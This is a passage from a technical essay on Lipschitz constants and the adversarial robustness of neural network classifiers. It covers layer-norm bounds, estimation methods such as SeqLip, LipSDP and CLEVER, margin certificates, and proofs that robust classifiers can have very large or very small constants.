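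This restriction applies to ReLU and similar activations, and a different activation can remove it. Anil and colleagues use GroupSort, which divides a layer's units into groups and sorts the values within each group. Sorting only rearranges values, so it preserves the gradient's norm. For example, a GroupSort network can compute |x| exactly with two layers of spectral norm 1. The first layer produces x/√2 and −x/√2, GroupSort sorts them, and the second layer subtracts the smaller from the larger and divides by √2. Anil and colleagues prove that networks of this kind can approximate any function with Lipschitz constant 1. Small norms therefore prevent a ReLU network from computing some functions that a GroupSort network with the same norms can compute.

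### Raising the norms without changing the function

For the |x| network, the product of the layer norms overestimates the Lipschitz constant only by a factor of 2. Proposition 1 of Liang and Huang shows that the overestimate can be arbitrarily large, because some ReLU networks have a Lipschitz constant of 0 even though every layer norm is as large as we like. In their proof, every layer is diagonal, so it multiplies each coordinate separately, and two consecutive layers have no nonzero coordinate in common. For example, one layer could multiply its two inputs by 1,000 and 0, and the next could multiply them by 0 and 1,000. The second layer then removes the only coordinate that the first one kept, so the output doesn't depend on the input.

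A defender of small norms could object that such a network is useless, since it gives the same output for every input, and that large norms still make the Lipschitz constant large in any useful network.

The |x| network answers this objection with two extra hidden units. Give one an incoming weight of 1,000 and an outgoing weight of 0, and give the other an incoming weight of 0 and an outgoing weight of 1,000:

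| Hidden unit | Incoming weight | Outgoing weight | Contribution to the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | ReLU(x) |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | ReLU(−x) |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 |

The ℓ∞ norms are now 1,000 and 1,002, so the product bound has risen from 2 to 1,002,000. The network still computes |x|, so its true Lipschitz constant is still 1.

The same trick works on any ReLU network with a hidden layer, including a robust image classifier. It can make the layer norms enormous without changing any of the network's outputs, and therefore without changing its robust accuracy. So no theorem can derive a large Lipschitz constant, or fragile predictions, from large layer norms alone.

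This example tells us little about trained networks, because units 3 and 4 are useless and could be pruned, and ordinary weight decay would shrink their weights towards zero. But norms can also change in networks with no useless units, so removing such units wouldn't necessarily make the norms informative.

### Rescaling and batch normalisation

For any positive number c, ReLU(c · z) = c · ReLU(z). If we multiply a layer's weights and biases by c and divide the next layer's weights by c, the network computes the same function. With c = 1,000, the ℓ∞ norms of the two layers in the original |x| network change from 1 and 2 to 1,000 and 0.002. A large norm in one layer therefore doesn't imply a large Lipschitz constant, because the norms of other layers may be small.

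Rescaling a single unit can change the product bound, even though rescaling whole layers doesn't. If we multiply the first hidden unit's incoming weight by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10, the first layer becomes the column (10, −1), with ℓ∞ norm 10, and the second becomes the row (0.1, 1), with ℓ∞ norm 1.1. The product bound rises from 2 to 11, although each unit contributes the same amount to the output as before. The final layer's outputs can't be rescaled this way, because no later layer can undo the change.

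Batch normalisation lets the norms vary even more freely. It multiplies each channel by γ/σ, where γ is learned and σ is, during training, the channel's standard deviation over the current batch of images. Multiplying a channel's weights by 100 also makes σ 100 times larger, so the division cancels the change, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that implementations add to avoid dividing by zero. The average σ stored in the trained network is then also 100 times larger.

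Suppose the absolute weights of one output channel add up to 3, σ is 1.5 and γ is 1. Folding the factor γ/σ into the weights gives a sum of 2. If we multiply the weights by 100, their sum becomes 300 and σ becomes 150, so the folded sum is still 2. The raw convolution norms of the two networks differ a hundredfold, even though the networks compute the same function, so a comparison between networks should use folded norms. Even folded norms aren't unique, since we can still rescale each channel between one folded layer and the next.

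Such rescaling does seem to happen during training. When Liang and Huang penalised the norms of convolutional and fully connected layers, the norms of the unpenalised batch-normalisation layers grew very large in some runs. They suggest that this compensated for the smaller weights. Shrinking the convolutional weights lowers the penalty, and larger values of γ/σ can preserve the function, so a penalty must also cover γ/σ to limit the network's product bound.

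### Estimating the true constant

Measuring how loose the product bound is in practice requires the true Lipschitz constant, or at least a better estimate of it. Scaman and Virmaux (2018), in *Lipschitz regularity of deep neural networks*, proved that computing the constant exactly is NP-hard even for two-layer ReLU networks. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can do it for every such network in time polynomial in the network's size. The difficulty is that a hundred hidden units have about 10³⁰ combinations of active and inactive units, and each combination can have a different slope. They show that finding the steepest one is as hard as maximising a convex quadratic function over a hypercube, which was already known to be NP-hard.

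Researchers therefore compute lower and upper bounds on the constant. The slope at any single input is a lower bound, and so is the steepest slope in a large sample. For upper bounds, Scaman and Virmaux wrote AutoLip, a program that extends the product bound to networks with branches by adding the bounds of branches whose outputs are summed. They also devised SeqLip, which gives a tighter upper bound for plain sequences of layers by accounting for how well neighbouring layers align.

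Scaman and Virmaux estimated how much the alignment between successive layers matters in an idealised case where each layer stretches one random direction far more than all the others. In a wide network, the direction that one layer stretches most is nearly at right angles to the direction that the next layer stretches most. ReLU can improve the match by zeroing the coordinates where the two directions have opposite signs, but even the best choice of active units passes on only 1/π of the stretch, or about 32%. With five linear layers and four ReLU layers between them, SeqLip is lower than the product bound by a factor of π⁴, or about 100. Real layers have several strongly stretched directions, and training may align them, so Scaman and Virmaux regard this as the best improvement to hope for from SeqLip.

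They also trained small networks on data with two input dimensions, where a grid search over the inputs comes very close to the true constant:

| Layers | Product bound | SeqLip | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 33.0 | 21.5 | 6.56 |
| 5 | 134 | 72.9 | 7.10 |
| 7 | 295 | 130 | 6.51 |
| 10 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 |

The product bound is 5 times too high with four layers and over 1,100 times too high with ten. It also ranks the networks in the wrong order, since the seven-layer network has a product bound nine times that of the four-layer network but a slightly smaller Lipschitz constant.

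For a ten-layer convolutional network trained on MNIST, the product bound was 4.5 million, SeqLip gave 820,000, and the steepest slope Scaman and Virmaux's search found was about 108. The true constant could be well above 108, because the same search method found only a third of the true value for the ten-layer network in the table. For AlexNet, SeqLip reduced the product bound from 36 million to about 5.5 million. Scaman and Virmaux thought 36 million was probably far too high, but did not establish how close either figure is to the true constant.

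Semidefinite programming can give much tighter upper bounds. Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, start from the fact that a line joining any two points on the ReLU curve has a slope between 0 and 1. If a hidden unit's input changes by Δz and its output by Δh, it follows that

Δh · (Δz − Δh) ≥ 0

Their method, LipSDP, keeps only this inequality for each unit and discards everything else about ReLU. For a network with one hidden layer, it gives unit i a weight λᵢ ≥ 0 and looks for the smallest ρ for which

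ρ · ‖Δx‖² − ‖Δf‖² − 2 · Σᵢ λᵢ · Δhᵢ · (Δzᵢ − Δhᵢ) ≥ 0

holds for every change Δx in the input and every Δh in the hidden units, where Δf is the resulting change in the output. The sum can't be negative for changes that really occur, so ‖Δf‖² is at most ρ · ‖Δx‖², and √ρ is an upper bound on the ℓ2 Lipschitz constant. The left-hand side is quadratic, which turns the requirement into a condition on a single matrix that standard solvers can handle.

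In the |x| network, setting ρ and both weights to 1 turns the left-hand side into (Δx − Δh₁ + Δh₂)², which is never negative. LipSDP therefore gives a bound of 1, which is the exact Lipschitz constant, whereas the product bound was 2.

Fazlyab and colleagues report that their bounds on MNIST networks almost coincide with the true constant. Part of their evidence needs a caveat. Their most accurate variant adds an inequality for each pair of hidden units,

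(Δh₁ − Δh₂) · ((Δz₁ − Δz₂) − (Δh₁ − Δh₂)) ≥ 0

and this inequality can fail. If one unit's input rises from 0 to 1 and the other's from −1 to 0, both inputs change by 1 but the outputs change by 1 and 0, and the left-hand side is −1. The variants without these pairs still give valid upper bounds. With them, the result may lie below the true constant, so its closeness to a lower bound doesn't show that it is accurate.

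The method also requires a lot of computation, because the matrix grows with the total number of hidden units. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) splits the large matrix condition into an equivalent set of smaller ones, which gives the same bound with less computation. The advantage grows with the network's depth.

### Random networks and large trained networks

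For networks with random weights, theory can now say how large the constant is without computing it. Dirksen, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal estimates for the ℓ^p-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks*, study networks with d inputs, one output and L hidden layers of equal width, using a variant of a common random initialisation. If all the biases are zero and the layers are wide enough, the ℓ2 Lipschitz constant is, with high probability and up to a constant factor,

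√(d · ln(e · L))

This formula grows slowly with depth, increasing by a factor of 1.8 from one hidden layer to ten. The nine extra layers multiply the product bound by about 11,600, because each wide hidden layer after the first has a spectral norm of about 2√2, by a standard result on random matrices. With these weights, a layer followed by ReLU preserves the squared length of a given input on average, while its spectral norm measures how much it stretches the direction it stretches most, and nothing aligns these directions across successive random layers.

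The theorem requires the width of the layers to be at least of the order of d · L⁶ · ln(e · L), which for ten hidden layers is over three million times the number of inputs. For networks with nonzero biases, Dirksen and colleagues prove a weaker upper bound that grows with the square root of the depth. An earlier upper bound for deep networks with biases grew exponentially.

Training changes the weights, so results for random networks may not hold for trained ones. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, tracked upper and lower bounds on the network's Lipschitz constant during training. The upper bound was the product of the layers' constants, and the lower bound was the steepest slope at any of the data points they sampled. For ResNet50, a 50-layer image classifier trained on ImageNet photographs, the bounds were about 40 orders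 of magnitude apart. The upper bound was already around 10²⁷ before training began. For vision transformers they could report only lower bounds, because the attention layers have no finite global constant.

The true constant could lie anywhere in that gap, since the lower bound only covers slopes at data points and the network may be steeper elsewhere. Khromov and Singh searched for steeper places. In a two-dimensional problem with three classes, the steepest slope was 135.8 at the training points and only 144.2 at a million points spread over the whole input region, compared with a product bound of 389.1. For ResNet18, they took the 1,000 images with the steepest slopes and measured the slope at a million mixtures of them. These slopes were generally higher than at ordinary training images, but by less than a factor of 2.

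Neither test rules out steep regions far from the data in a large network, because the first covers the whole region only in two dimensions and the second examines a network of realistic size only between images. But they suggest that the slopes an attacker encounters near real images, which are the ones that matter for robustness, are closer to the lower bound than to the product bound.

A loose product bound would still be useful for comparing networks' Lipschitz constants if it were too high by the same factor for every network. In some of Khromov and Singh's experiments, the product bound and the lower bound move together. When they trained convolutional networks of increasing width on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, both bounds rose with width until the network could just fit its training data, then fell. In a fully connected network with hidden layers of 256 units,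 training multiplied the product bound by 66 and the lower bound by 63. But with 65,536 units, it multiplied the product bound by only 10 and the lower bound by 40.

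## How Lipschitz constants and margins together decide robustness

A prediction changes when another class's logit overtakes the winning one. The distance an attacker must move the input to cause this depends on the size of the winning logit's lead and how fast that lead can shrink. A Lipschitz constant limits only how fast the lead can shrink.

### The margin certificate

Suppose a network correctly assigns the input x to class c. For a rival class j, let g be the lead of c over j, meaning the logit of c minus the logit of j. If g has Lipschitz constant L, then for any perturbation δ

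g(x + δ) ≥ g(x) − L · ‖δ‖

The right-hand side is positive whenever ‖δ‖ is less than g(x)/L, so no perturbation smaller than that can put class j ahead. The smallest of these ratios over all other classes is a radius within which the prediction can't change.

For example, a picture of a cat might get logits of 7 for "cat", 4 for "dog" and 1 for "ship", so "cat" leads "dog" by 3 and "ship" by 6. If these leads have Lipschitz constants of 6 and 20, no perturbation smaller than 3/6 = 0.5 can raise "dog" above "cat", and none smaller than 6/20 = 0.3 can raise "ship" above "cat". The guaranteed radius is therefore 0.3, limited by "ship" even though "dog" has the second-highest logit.

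With many classes it is easier to use one constant for the whole vector of logits. Tsuzuku and colleagues proved that if this vector has ℓ2 Lipschitz constant L, no perturbation with an ℓ2 norm below

margin / (√2 · L)

can change the prediction. The factor √2 comes from the attacker's best use of a limited movement. If the vector can move by at most a distance s, the quickest way to close the gap is to lower the correct logit by s/√2 and raise the rival by s/√2, which reduces the margin by √2 · s. For the cat picture, with a margin of 3 and L = 15, the radius is about 0.14. If L measures both input and output changes in the ℓ∞ norm, each logit can move by the full L · ‖δ‖, so the factor is 2 instead of √2.

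Tsuzuku and colleagues also give a version that treats the last layer separately. It multiplies the Lipschitz constant of the earlier layers by the length of wᶜ − wʲ, the difference between the two classes' weight vectors, so any weights that the classes share cancel. For example, if the weight vectors are (5, 1) and (5, −1), their difference has length 2, while the layer's spectral norm is about 7.07. The first formula, which includes a factor of √2, would divide the margin by 10 times the earlier layers' constant, and this one divides it by only 2 times that constant.

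Hein and Andriushchenko use a local constant. For any R, let L(R) be the Lipschitz constant of the lead within distance R of x. The prediction can't change within the radius

min( g(x) / L(R), R )

and one can choose whichever R gives the largest result. The cap at R is necessary because L(R) gives no information about the function outside the ball. Suppose the lead is 3, with a slope of at most 2 within distance 1 of x and at most 10 further out. The global constant guarantees a radius of 3/10 = 0.3. With R = 1, the ratio is 3/2, which the cap reduces to 1.

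Even this is slightly pessimistic. Over the first unit of distance the lead falls by at most 2, and losing the remaining 1 takes at least another 0.1 of distance, so the true safe radius is at least 1.1. Hein and Andriushchenko's proof loses the extra 0.1 when it replaces the slope accumulated along the path with the steepest slope in the ball. For a linear classifier the slope is the same everywhere, so their radius is exact.

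### Why the constant alone decides nothing

Rescaling all the logits doesn't change any predictions. If we multiply them by 100, the cat picture's margin rises from 3 to 300 and L from 15 to 1,500, but the guaranteed radius is still 0.14. We therefore can't judge whether a Lipschitz constant of 1,500 is good or bad without knowing the margins.

*LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) applies this reasoning to softmax, the function that turns logits into probabilities. Temperature scaling divides a trained network's logits by a number T so that its confidence better matches how often it is right. With T = 3, the probability of "cat" in the example falls from 95% to 67%. But the margin and the Lipschitz constant both shrink by a factor of 3, so the guaranteed radius doesn't change.

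The scale of the logits does matter during training, because the usual loss, cross-entropy, keeps falling as the margin grows, even after the prediction is correct. A network with a low limit on L can't produce large margins, so its loss stays high. Dividing the logits by a small temperature inside the loss removes this difficulty. As Chiron and colleagues point out, this has the same effect as raising L. A network limited to L = 1 and trained with a temperature of 0.1 is equivalent to one limited to L = 10 and trained with a temperature of 1, so the strictness of a limit on L also depends on the temperature.

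Training for too much stability can produce a constant classifier, which has L = 0 and, on CIFAR-10's ten equally common classes, a robust accuracy of 10% at every attack radius. During training, Tsuzuku and colleagues add √2 · c · L to every logit except the correct one, so a network gets a low loss only if its margins guarantee a radius of about c. They note that constant functions become optimal if c is extremely large.

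Lassance, Gripon and colleagues (2019), in *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures*, compared several CIFAR-10 networks by adding random noise to training images and measuring how steeply the outputs changed. Outputs changed least steeply in a PGD-trained network and in L2NN, whose design limits its ℓ2 Lipschitz constant. The PGD-trained network misclassified 12.8% of clean test images and 18.8% of images with common corruptions, while L2NN misclassified 20.9% and 28.5%. The comparison is rough because the networks had different architectures and the corruptions were not worst-case attacks, but L2NN's low steepness did not make it the more accurate of the two.

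### Is the local constant "what really matters"?

Liang and Huang conclude that "what really matters" is a network's local Lipschitz property, not its global one. A small local constant is sufficient for a robust prediction if the margin is large enough, but it isn't necessary.

Suppose the correct class's lead at input x is 2 + sin(1000x). The slope reaches 1,000 within any interval longer than about 0.003, so the local Lipschitz constant is 1,000 even in a tiny ball. At x = 0 the certificate therefore guarantees a radius of only 2/1,000 = 0.002. But the lead stays between 1 and 3 for every x, so no perturbation, however large, can change the prediction.

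The same thing can happen under Liang and Huang's own definition of robust accuracy. Their theoretical classifier outputs a real number and predicts the nearest of the class labels 1, 2, 3 and so on. A data point counts as robust if the output stays within 0.5 of its true label throughout the ball of radius ε around it. If the data are separated, a classifier can output exactly the true label throughout all of these balls. If we then add 0.4 · sin(kx₁) to its output, where x₁ is the first pixel, the output in these balls is never more than 0.4 from the true label, so robust accuracy is 100% for every k. With ε = 8/255 and k = 1,000, the local Lipschitz constant around every data point is 400, and it grows without limit as k increases.

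Researchers often measure the Lipschitz constant of the whole logit vector, which can be large even when the differences between logits change slowly. For example, adding 1,000 · x₁ to every logit makes each logit very steep but doesn't change the differences between them, the predictions, or the softmax probabilities. Hein and Andriushchenko avoid this problem by using logit differences, but their approach still has the problem shown by the sine wave.

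The local constant times ε greatly overestimates how far the lead can fall if the function is steep only over short distances or only in directions that increase the lead. A version of Liang and Huang's claim is exactly true for the final decision rather than the logits. A correct prediction is robust if and only if the decision is constant throughout the ball, which means that the decision, written as a vector with 1 for the chosen class and 0 elsewhere, has a local Lipschitz constant of zero.

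Training might never produce a sine wave like this, so it is worth checking how well local constants predict robustness in real networks. Tsuzuku and colleagues divided the margin by an estimate of the local constant and compared the result with the smallest successful perturbation that an attack called DeepFool could find:

| Network | Perturbation found ÷ (margin ÷ local constant) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 1.82 |
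| Adversarial training | more than 2.4 |
| Training for large margins relative to L | 1.15 |

Both quantities in the comparison are uncertain, because DeepFool can miss smaller perturbations and the local constants are only the steepest slopes found. Still, the ratios are near 2 rather than in the thousands, so the local constant and the margin together roughly predicted robustness. They were least accurate for the adversarially trained network, which seems to have been more robust than expected from its local constant.

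In the ordinary network, replacing the computed upper bound on the global constant with the estimated global constant increased the radius by a factor of about 40. Switching from that estimate to the local constant increased it by a factor of only 1.13. So for this network, a global certificate was weak mainly because the upper bound was loose, and much less because global and local steepness differed.

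### The minimum constant that accuracy requires

An accurate classifier has to give different outputs to different classes, and if two inputs from different classes are close together, its output must change quickly between them. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, found that the closest two CIFAR-10 training images with different labels are 0.212 apart in the ℓ∞ norm. Consider a two-class classifier that has to separate this pair, giving one image a score of +1 and the other −1. Its score must change by 2 over a distance of 0.212, so

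L ≥ 2 / 0.212 ≈ 9.4

No function with a smaller constant can produce these two scores, whatever its architecture. A constant of 9.4 is also enough for the entire training set. Yang and colleagues define the function

f(x) = (distance to the nearest negative example − distance to the nearest positive example) / (2r)

where 2r is the smallest distance between the classes, here 0.212. When x moves, each of the two distances changes by at most the length of the move. Their difference changes at most twice as fast, so f has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/r, or about 9.4. A positive example is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from the other, so its score is at least +1. In the same way, every negative example scores −1 or lower.

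This minimum is compatible with robustness at the usual attack radius of 8/255. The prediction changes only if the score f changes sign, so with scores of at least 1 in size, the certificate covers that radius if L is at most 255/8, or about 31.9. Any constant between 9.4 and 31.9 allows a classifier to fit these training images and be provably robust on them at that radius. The upper limit falls as the attack radius grows, reaching 9.4 at a radius of 0.106. This is half the distance between the two closest images, so at any larger radius the balls around them overlap and no classifier can be robust on both.

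The minimum of 9.4 depends on using ±1 as the scores. With scores of ±0.1, it would be 0.94. At any scale, the certificate can't guarantee a radius above 0.106 for both images of the closest pair, because if their scores are +m and −m, then L must be at least 2m/0.212.

Some arguments that low Lipschitz constants harm accuracy depend on requiring outputs of a particular size. Lassance and colleagues calculate that limiting the constant to less than about 4 stops the training error from reaching zero on several image datasets, but they assume that the network must output exactly 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Without that assumption, a network can classify every CIFAR-10 training image correctly with L = 1, or even L = 0.01, if its margins are small enough. Liang and Huang's example of fitting 1/x has the same limitation. Between 0.5 and 1, the function 1/(4x) has a Lipschitz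 constant of 1 and ranks the inputs in the same order as 1/x, which is enough for a classifier that compares its score with a threshold.

In practice, the loss and the architecture can still make a low limit on the Lipschitz constant L harmful. The certificate also requires a computable upper bound on L, and lowering that bound may reduce the network's accuracy.

The minimum requires only that the output change steeply somewhere on the line between the two images. In an example from Lassance and colleagues, the output jumps from one class to the other halfway between two points and is flat everywhere else.

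### Estimating the radius by sampling: CLEVER

The local certificate requires the steepest slope of the lead anywhere in a ball. For an image with thousands of pixel values, an exhaustive search is impossible. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* introduced CLEVER (Cross Lipschitz Extreme Value for nEtwork Robustness), which estimates the steepest slope from random samples. For one image and one rival class it works as follows:

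1. Pick 1,024 random points in a ball around the image, compute the slope of the lead at each by backpropagation, and keep the largest.
2. Repeat this 500 times, which gives 500 maxima from 512,000 slopes.
3. Fit a reverse Weibull distribution to the maxima. This is one of the three families of distributions that maxima of random samples can approach as the samples grow, and it has a finite upper end.
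4. Use the upper end as the estimate of the local Lipschitz constant, and divide the lead by it.

The result, capped at the radius of the ball, is the CLEVER score. Repeating the procedure for every other class and taking the lowest score covers attacks that can succeed with any wrong answer.

CLEVER was designed to measure robustness without depending on a particular attack. An attack that succeeds with a perturbation of 0.2 shows only that the smallest successful perturbation is at most 0.2. The CLEVER score estimates a lower bound instead, a radius within which no attack works. For a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, the average ℓ2 score was 0.072, and a strong attack by Carlini and Wagner needed an average perturbation of 0.195.

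CLEVER scores are not valid guarantees, because they sometimes exceeded the size of a successful perturbation. On ImageNet, this happened for at most 4% of images with two of the networks tested, but for up to 25% with the third, Inception-v3. The excess was usually small.

Another weakness is that the samples lie far from the image. The experiments used a ball of radius 5, and in 3,072 dimensions the chance that a uniformly random point in a ball lies more than 1% of the radius inside the surface is below one in a trillion. The samples for a CIFAR-10 image were thus about 5 away from it in the ℓ2 norm, while the attack found adversarial examples about 0.2 away. CLEVER can reach the right answer only if the slopes far from the image are a good guide to the steepest slope close to it.

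*Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size* (Goodfellow, 2018) raised a more basic objection, that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". A fragile network can be given a first step that rounds every pixel value up to the next of 255 levels. Ordinary 8-bit images already have values at these levels, so the step leaves them unchanged, and the network is as easy to fool with such images as before. But the network's output is now flat everywhere except at the jumps between levels, so every slope that CLEVER samples is zero, and CLEVER treats the network as perfectly robust. This is a case of gradient masking, in which a network's gradients become useless for finding adversarial examples that still exist.

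CLEVER is only meant for Lipschitz continuous functions, and a staircase isn't one, so Goodfellow replaces each jump with a steep but continuous ramp. If the ramps are narrow enough, the samples will probably miss them all. The ramps would have to be extremely narrow, because 512,000 samples of a CIFAR-10 image contain about 1.6 billion pixel values, and a single value on a ramp can reveal a slope far steeper than the original network's. The ramp version is mathematically valid, but the original, with exact rounding, is more likely to occur in practice. Computer arithmetic also rounds, and Goodfellow points out that a saturated sigmoid unit can have a gradient so small that the computer stores it as zero.

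Several of CLEVER's inventors replied later that year in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018). They argue that CLEVER is for people who know how their network processes its input. These users can pass the image through the rounding step but compute the gradient as if that step changed nothing. With this correction, masking no longer raised the score when they tested an ImageNet network against its most likely wrong answer. The average score was 0.142 without any masking step, 0.102 with images reduced from 8 bits per colour channel to 3, and 0.115 with JPEG compression.

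Weng and colleagues also tried a version that uses curvature. If the lead at x is γ, its slope there is b and its curvature in the ball is at most a, then the lead stays positive within the radius

(−b + √(b² + 2aγ)) / a

or within the ball, if that is smaller. This formula uses the slope at x itself, which one can compute exactly, but the maximum curvature still has to come from sampling. On a CIFAR-10 network with randomly chosen target classes, the average score was 0.036, compared with 0.049 for the original version, though the curvature version gave the higher score for 24% of the images.

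Their correction for masking works only if the user knows which step masks the gradient and can replace it. Goodfellow had already acknowledged that CLEVER might give reasonable estimates in such cases. He was more concerned about numerical errors that remove the gradient without warning, because a user who gets a high CLEVER score can't tell whether the network is robust or the estimate has failed.

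## Proofs that robust classifiers can have very large or very small Lipschitz constants

Liang and Huang prove that a robust network can have a very large global Lipschitz constant, so robustness doesn't require a small one. Other researchers have proved that robust classifiers with small constants exist for the same kind of data. These results are compatible because one dataset can have many robust classifiers. All of the proofs assume that points of different classes are not too close together.

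### Are real images separated?

Liang and Huang assume that points of different classes are always more than twice the attack radius ε apart. Some condition like this is necessary, because no classifier can be robust at two points of different classes if the balls of radius ε around them overlap.

They defend the assumption by calling an attack radius reasonable if people would give every altered image the same label as the original. At a reasonable radius, an image within reach of both a cat and a dog would need two labels from the same people, so there can't be one. This argument doesn't say which radii are reasonable, but Yang and colleagues measured how far apart the classes are in four image datasets. They searched for the closest pairs of images with different labels, using the ℓ∞ norm and pixel values from 0 to 1:

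| Dataset | Typical ε | Closest two training images | Closest test and training image | Half the training distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 | 0.106 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 | 0.090 |

SVHN consists of photographs of house numbers, and Restricted ImageNet contains images from some of the ImageNet classes. The assumption requires the distance to be a little more than 2ε, and in all four datasets it is at least 3ε.

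The last two rows leave out a few bad images. Yang and colleagues removed three of SVHN's 73,257 examples: two copies of one image with different labels, and another image that is mostly noise. In Restricted ImageNet they found three pairs of duplicates and two very noisy images. No classifier can get both copies right when their labels differ, so such pairs rule out perfect accuracy even without an attacker, but they are too rare to matter much.

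Most images are much further from other classes than these minimum distances. Huster and colleagues report that 95% of CIFAR-10 images are at least 0.392 from the nearest image of another class. The figure for MNIST is 0.980, and the largest possible ℓ∞ distance between two images is 1.

### Why a robust network exists

Liang and Huang's Theorem 2 says that if the data are separated, some neural network has a robust accuracy of 100%. In their setting, the network's single output has to stay within 0.5 of the true label throughout the ball of radius ε around each data point. The proof has three steps:

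1. **The classes' neighbourhoods are disjoint.** Draw a ball of radius ε around every data point and merge the balls of each class into one region, including its boundary. If the regions of two classes shared a point p, there would be data points from both classes within ε of p, or within a distance as close to ε as we like. The distance between the classes would then be at most 2ε, which contradicts the assumption.
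2. **The correct labels form a continuous function.** Let h equal 1 on the region of class 1, 2 on the region of class 2, and so on. Each point of a region has a small ball around it that contains no point of any other region, and h is constant on the part of the ball where it has a value. So h is continuous, even though it takes only whole-number values. It has no value in the gaps between regions, where it would otherwise have to jump.
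3. **A network can approximate this function.** The regions together form a closed and bounded set. By a universal approximation theorem, some network F stays within 0.1 of h everywhere on this set. Its output is therefore within 0.1 of the correct label for every data point and every permitted change to it.

Kidger and Lyons (2019), in *Universal Approximation with Deep Narrow Networks*, proved the approximation theorem used in step 3. It covers any continuous activation that isn't a straight line and has a continuous, nonzero derivative at one or more points, which includes ReLU. For a network with n inputs and m outputs, n + m + 2 units per hidden layer are enough if the number of layers is unlimited. For a CIFAR-10 image and one output, this is 3,075 units per layer. With ReLU, n + m + 1 units are enough. In each layer, n units pass the input to the next layer, m units store the outputs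 computed so far, and one unit does the new computation.

Liang and Huang contrast their theorem with an earlier one by Yang and colleagues, which constructs an abstract function from the data distribution without showing that a computer could run it. Theorem 2 does give a network, but h also depends on where the true classes lie, so nobody could write down the weights of F without knowing that.

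The proof also doesn't establish how steep F is. An approximation theorem of this kind controls only a network's values, and a network can stay within 0.1 of a constant while oscillating rapidly. Liang and Huang correctly explain that robust networks can have large global Lipschitz constants because their local constants near the data can be small, but this doesn't follow from the proof.

### Making the constant as large as we like

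Theorem 2 does not restrict the network's behavior away from the data. Liang and Huang use this freedom to prove that for separated data and any number ξ, some network has a robust accuracy of 100% and a Lipschitz constant of at least ξ (Proposition 2).

They add two boxes to the set on which h is defined. The first contains every input whose values all lie between 2 and 3, and the second every input whose values all lie between u and 4, where u is slightly more than 3. They set h to −1.1 on the first box and 0.1 on the second. The boxes don't touch each other or the data, so h is still continuous, and some network F stays within 0.1 of it.

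At the corner (3, 3, …, 3) of the first box, F is at most −1. At the corner (u, u, …, u) of the second, it is at least 0. The output therefore rises by at least 1 over an ℓ∞ distance of u − 3, so

L ≥ 1 / (u − 3)

With a gap of 0.001, the Lipschitz constant L is at least 1,000, and it grows without limit as the gap shrinks. In the ℓ2 norm the corners are √n times further apart, so for a CIFAR-10 image the same gap only implies that L is at least 18. Shrinking the gap still makes this lower bound as large as we want.

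The proposition would be trivial for a classifier that picks the highest logit, since rescaling the logits changes the Lipschitz constant but no predictions. Rescaling doesn't work here because the output has to be close to the number that labels the correct class.

The proposition also matters for layer norms, because their product is never below the true Lipschitz constant. If a robust ReLU network has a constant of at least 1,000, its layer norms must therefore multiply to at least 1,000. Such a network is robust even though its large norms do produce a steep function.

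### Steep slopes between real images

One could object that valid images only have pixel values between 0 and 1, so an attacker who must produce a valid image can never reach the boxes, where the values are between 2 and 4. Perhaps a robust network still needs a small Lipschitz constant on the cube of valid images.

The cube of valid images also has room between the classes. Let A and B be the two closest CIFAR-10 training images with different labels, which are 0.212 apart, and let m be their average. Then m is a valid image that is 0.106 from both A and B. Every training image has a different label from A or from B, so it is at least 0.212 from one of them and therefore at least 0.106 from m. This puts m well outside every ball of radius 8/255 (about 0.031) around a training image.

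We can now build a robust classifier with a steep spike at m:

- Within 0.04 of any training image of class c, the output is exactly c.
- Between 0.04 and 0.10 from the nearest such image, it falls in a straight line from c to 0.
- Everywhere else it is 0, apart from a spike max(0, 1 − 1000 · ‖x − m‖) in the ℓ∞ norm, which is 0 at all points more than 0.001 from m.

Training images from different classes are more than 0.20 apart, so no input can be within 0.10 of training images from two classes. The instructions for different classes therefore never conflict.

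This classifier has 100% robust accuracy on the training images at ε = 8/255. Its local Lipschitz constant is zero in every ball of that radius around a training image, because the output doesn't change there. Its global constant is 1,000, and a spike of slope one million would raise it to one million. A ReLU network can compute the function exactly, because ℓ∞ distances and straight-line ramps need only absolute values and maxima. ReLU units can compute both, using max(a, b) = a + ReLU(b − a) for the maxima.

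A blend of two photographs is not a natural image either, so a defender of small constants could narrow the claim again to exclude blends. But each exclusion leaves fewer inputs for the constant to cover, and once only the neighbourhoods of the data remain, the claim is about local constants instead of the global one.

### Robust classifiers with small constants

The separation that allows a huge constant also allows a small one. Yang and colleagues prove this in their Theorem 4.2, which extends the two-class function from the previous section to any number of classes. Let r be half the smallest distance between classes. Each class gets a score,

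score of class i = (distance from x to the nearest point of class i) / r

and the classifier picks the class with the lowest score. A data point has a score of 0 for its own class and at least 2 for every other. Moving it by less than r changes each score by less than 1, so its own class still has the lowest score. Robust accuracy is therefore 100% at any attack radius below r.

The theorem guarantees a Lipschitz constant of 1/r only within distance r of the data, but its proof shows that every score has a *global* constant of at most 1/r. As with the two-class function, this is because the distances never change faster than the input moves, even far from the data. For the training sets in the table, the bound is 2.7 for MNIST, 9.4 for CIFAR-10, 21 for SVHN and 11 for Restricted ImageNet.

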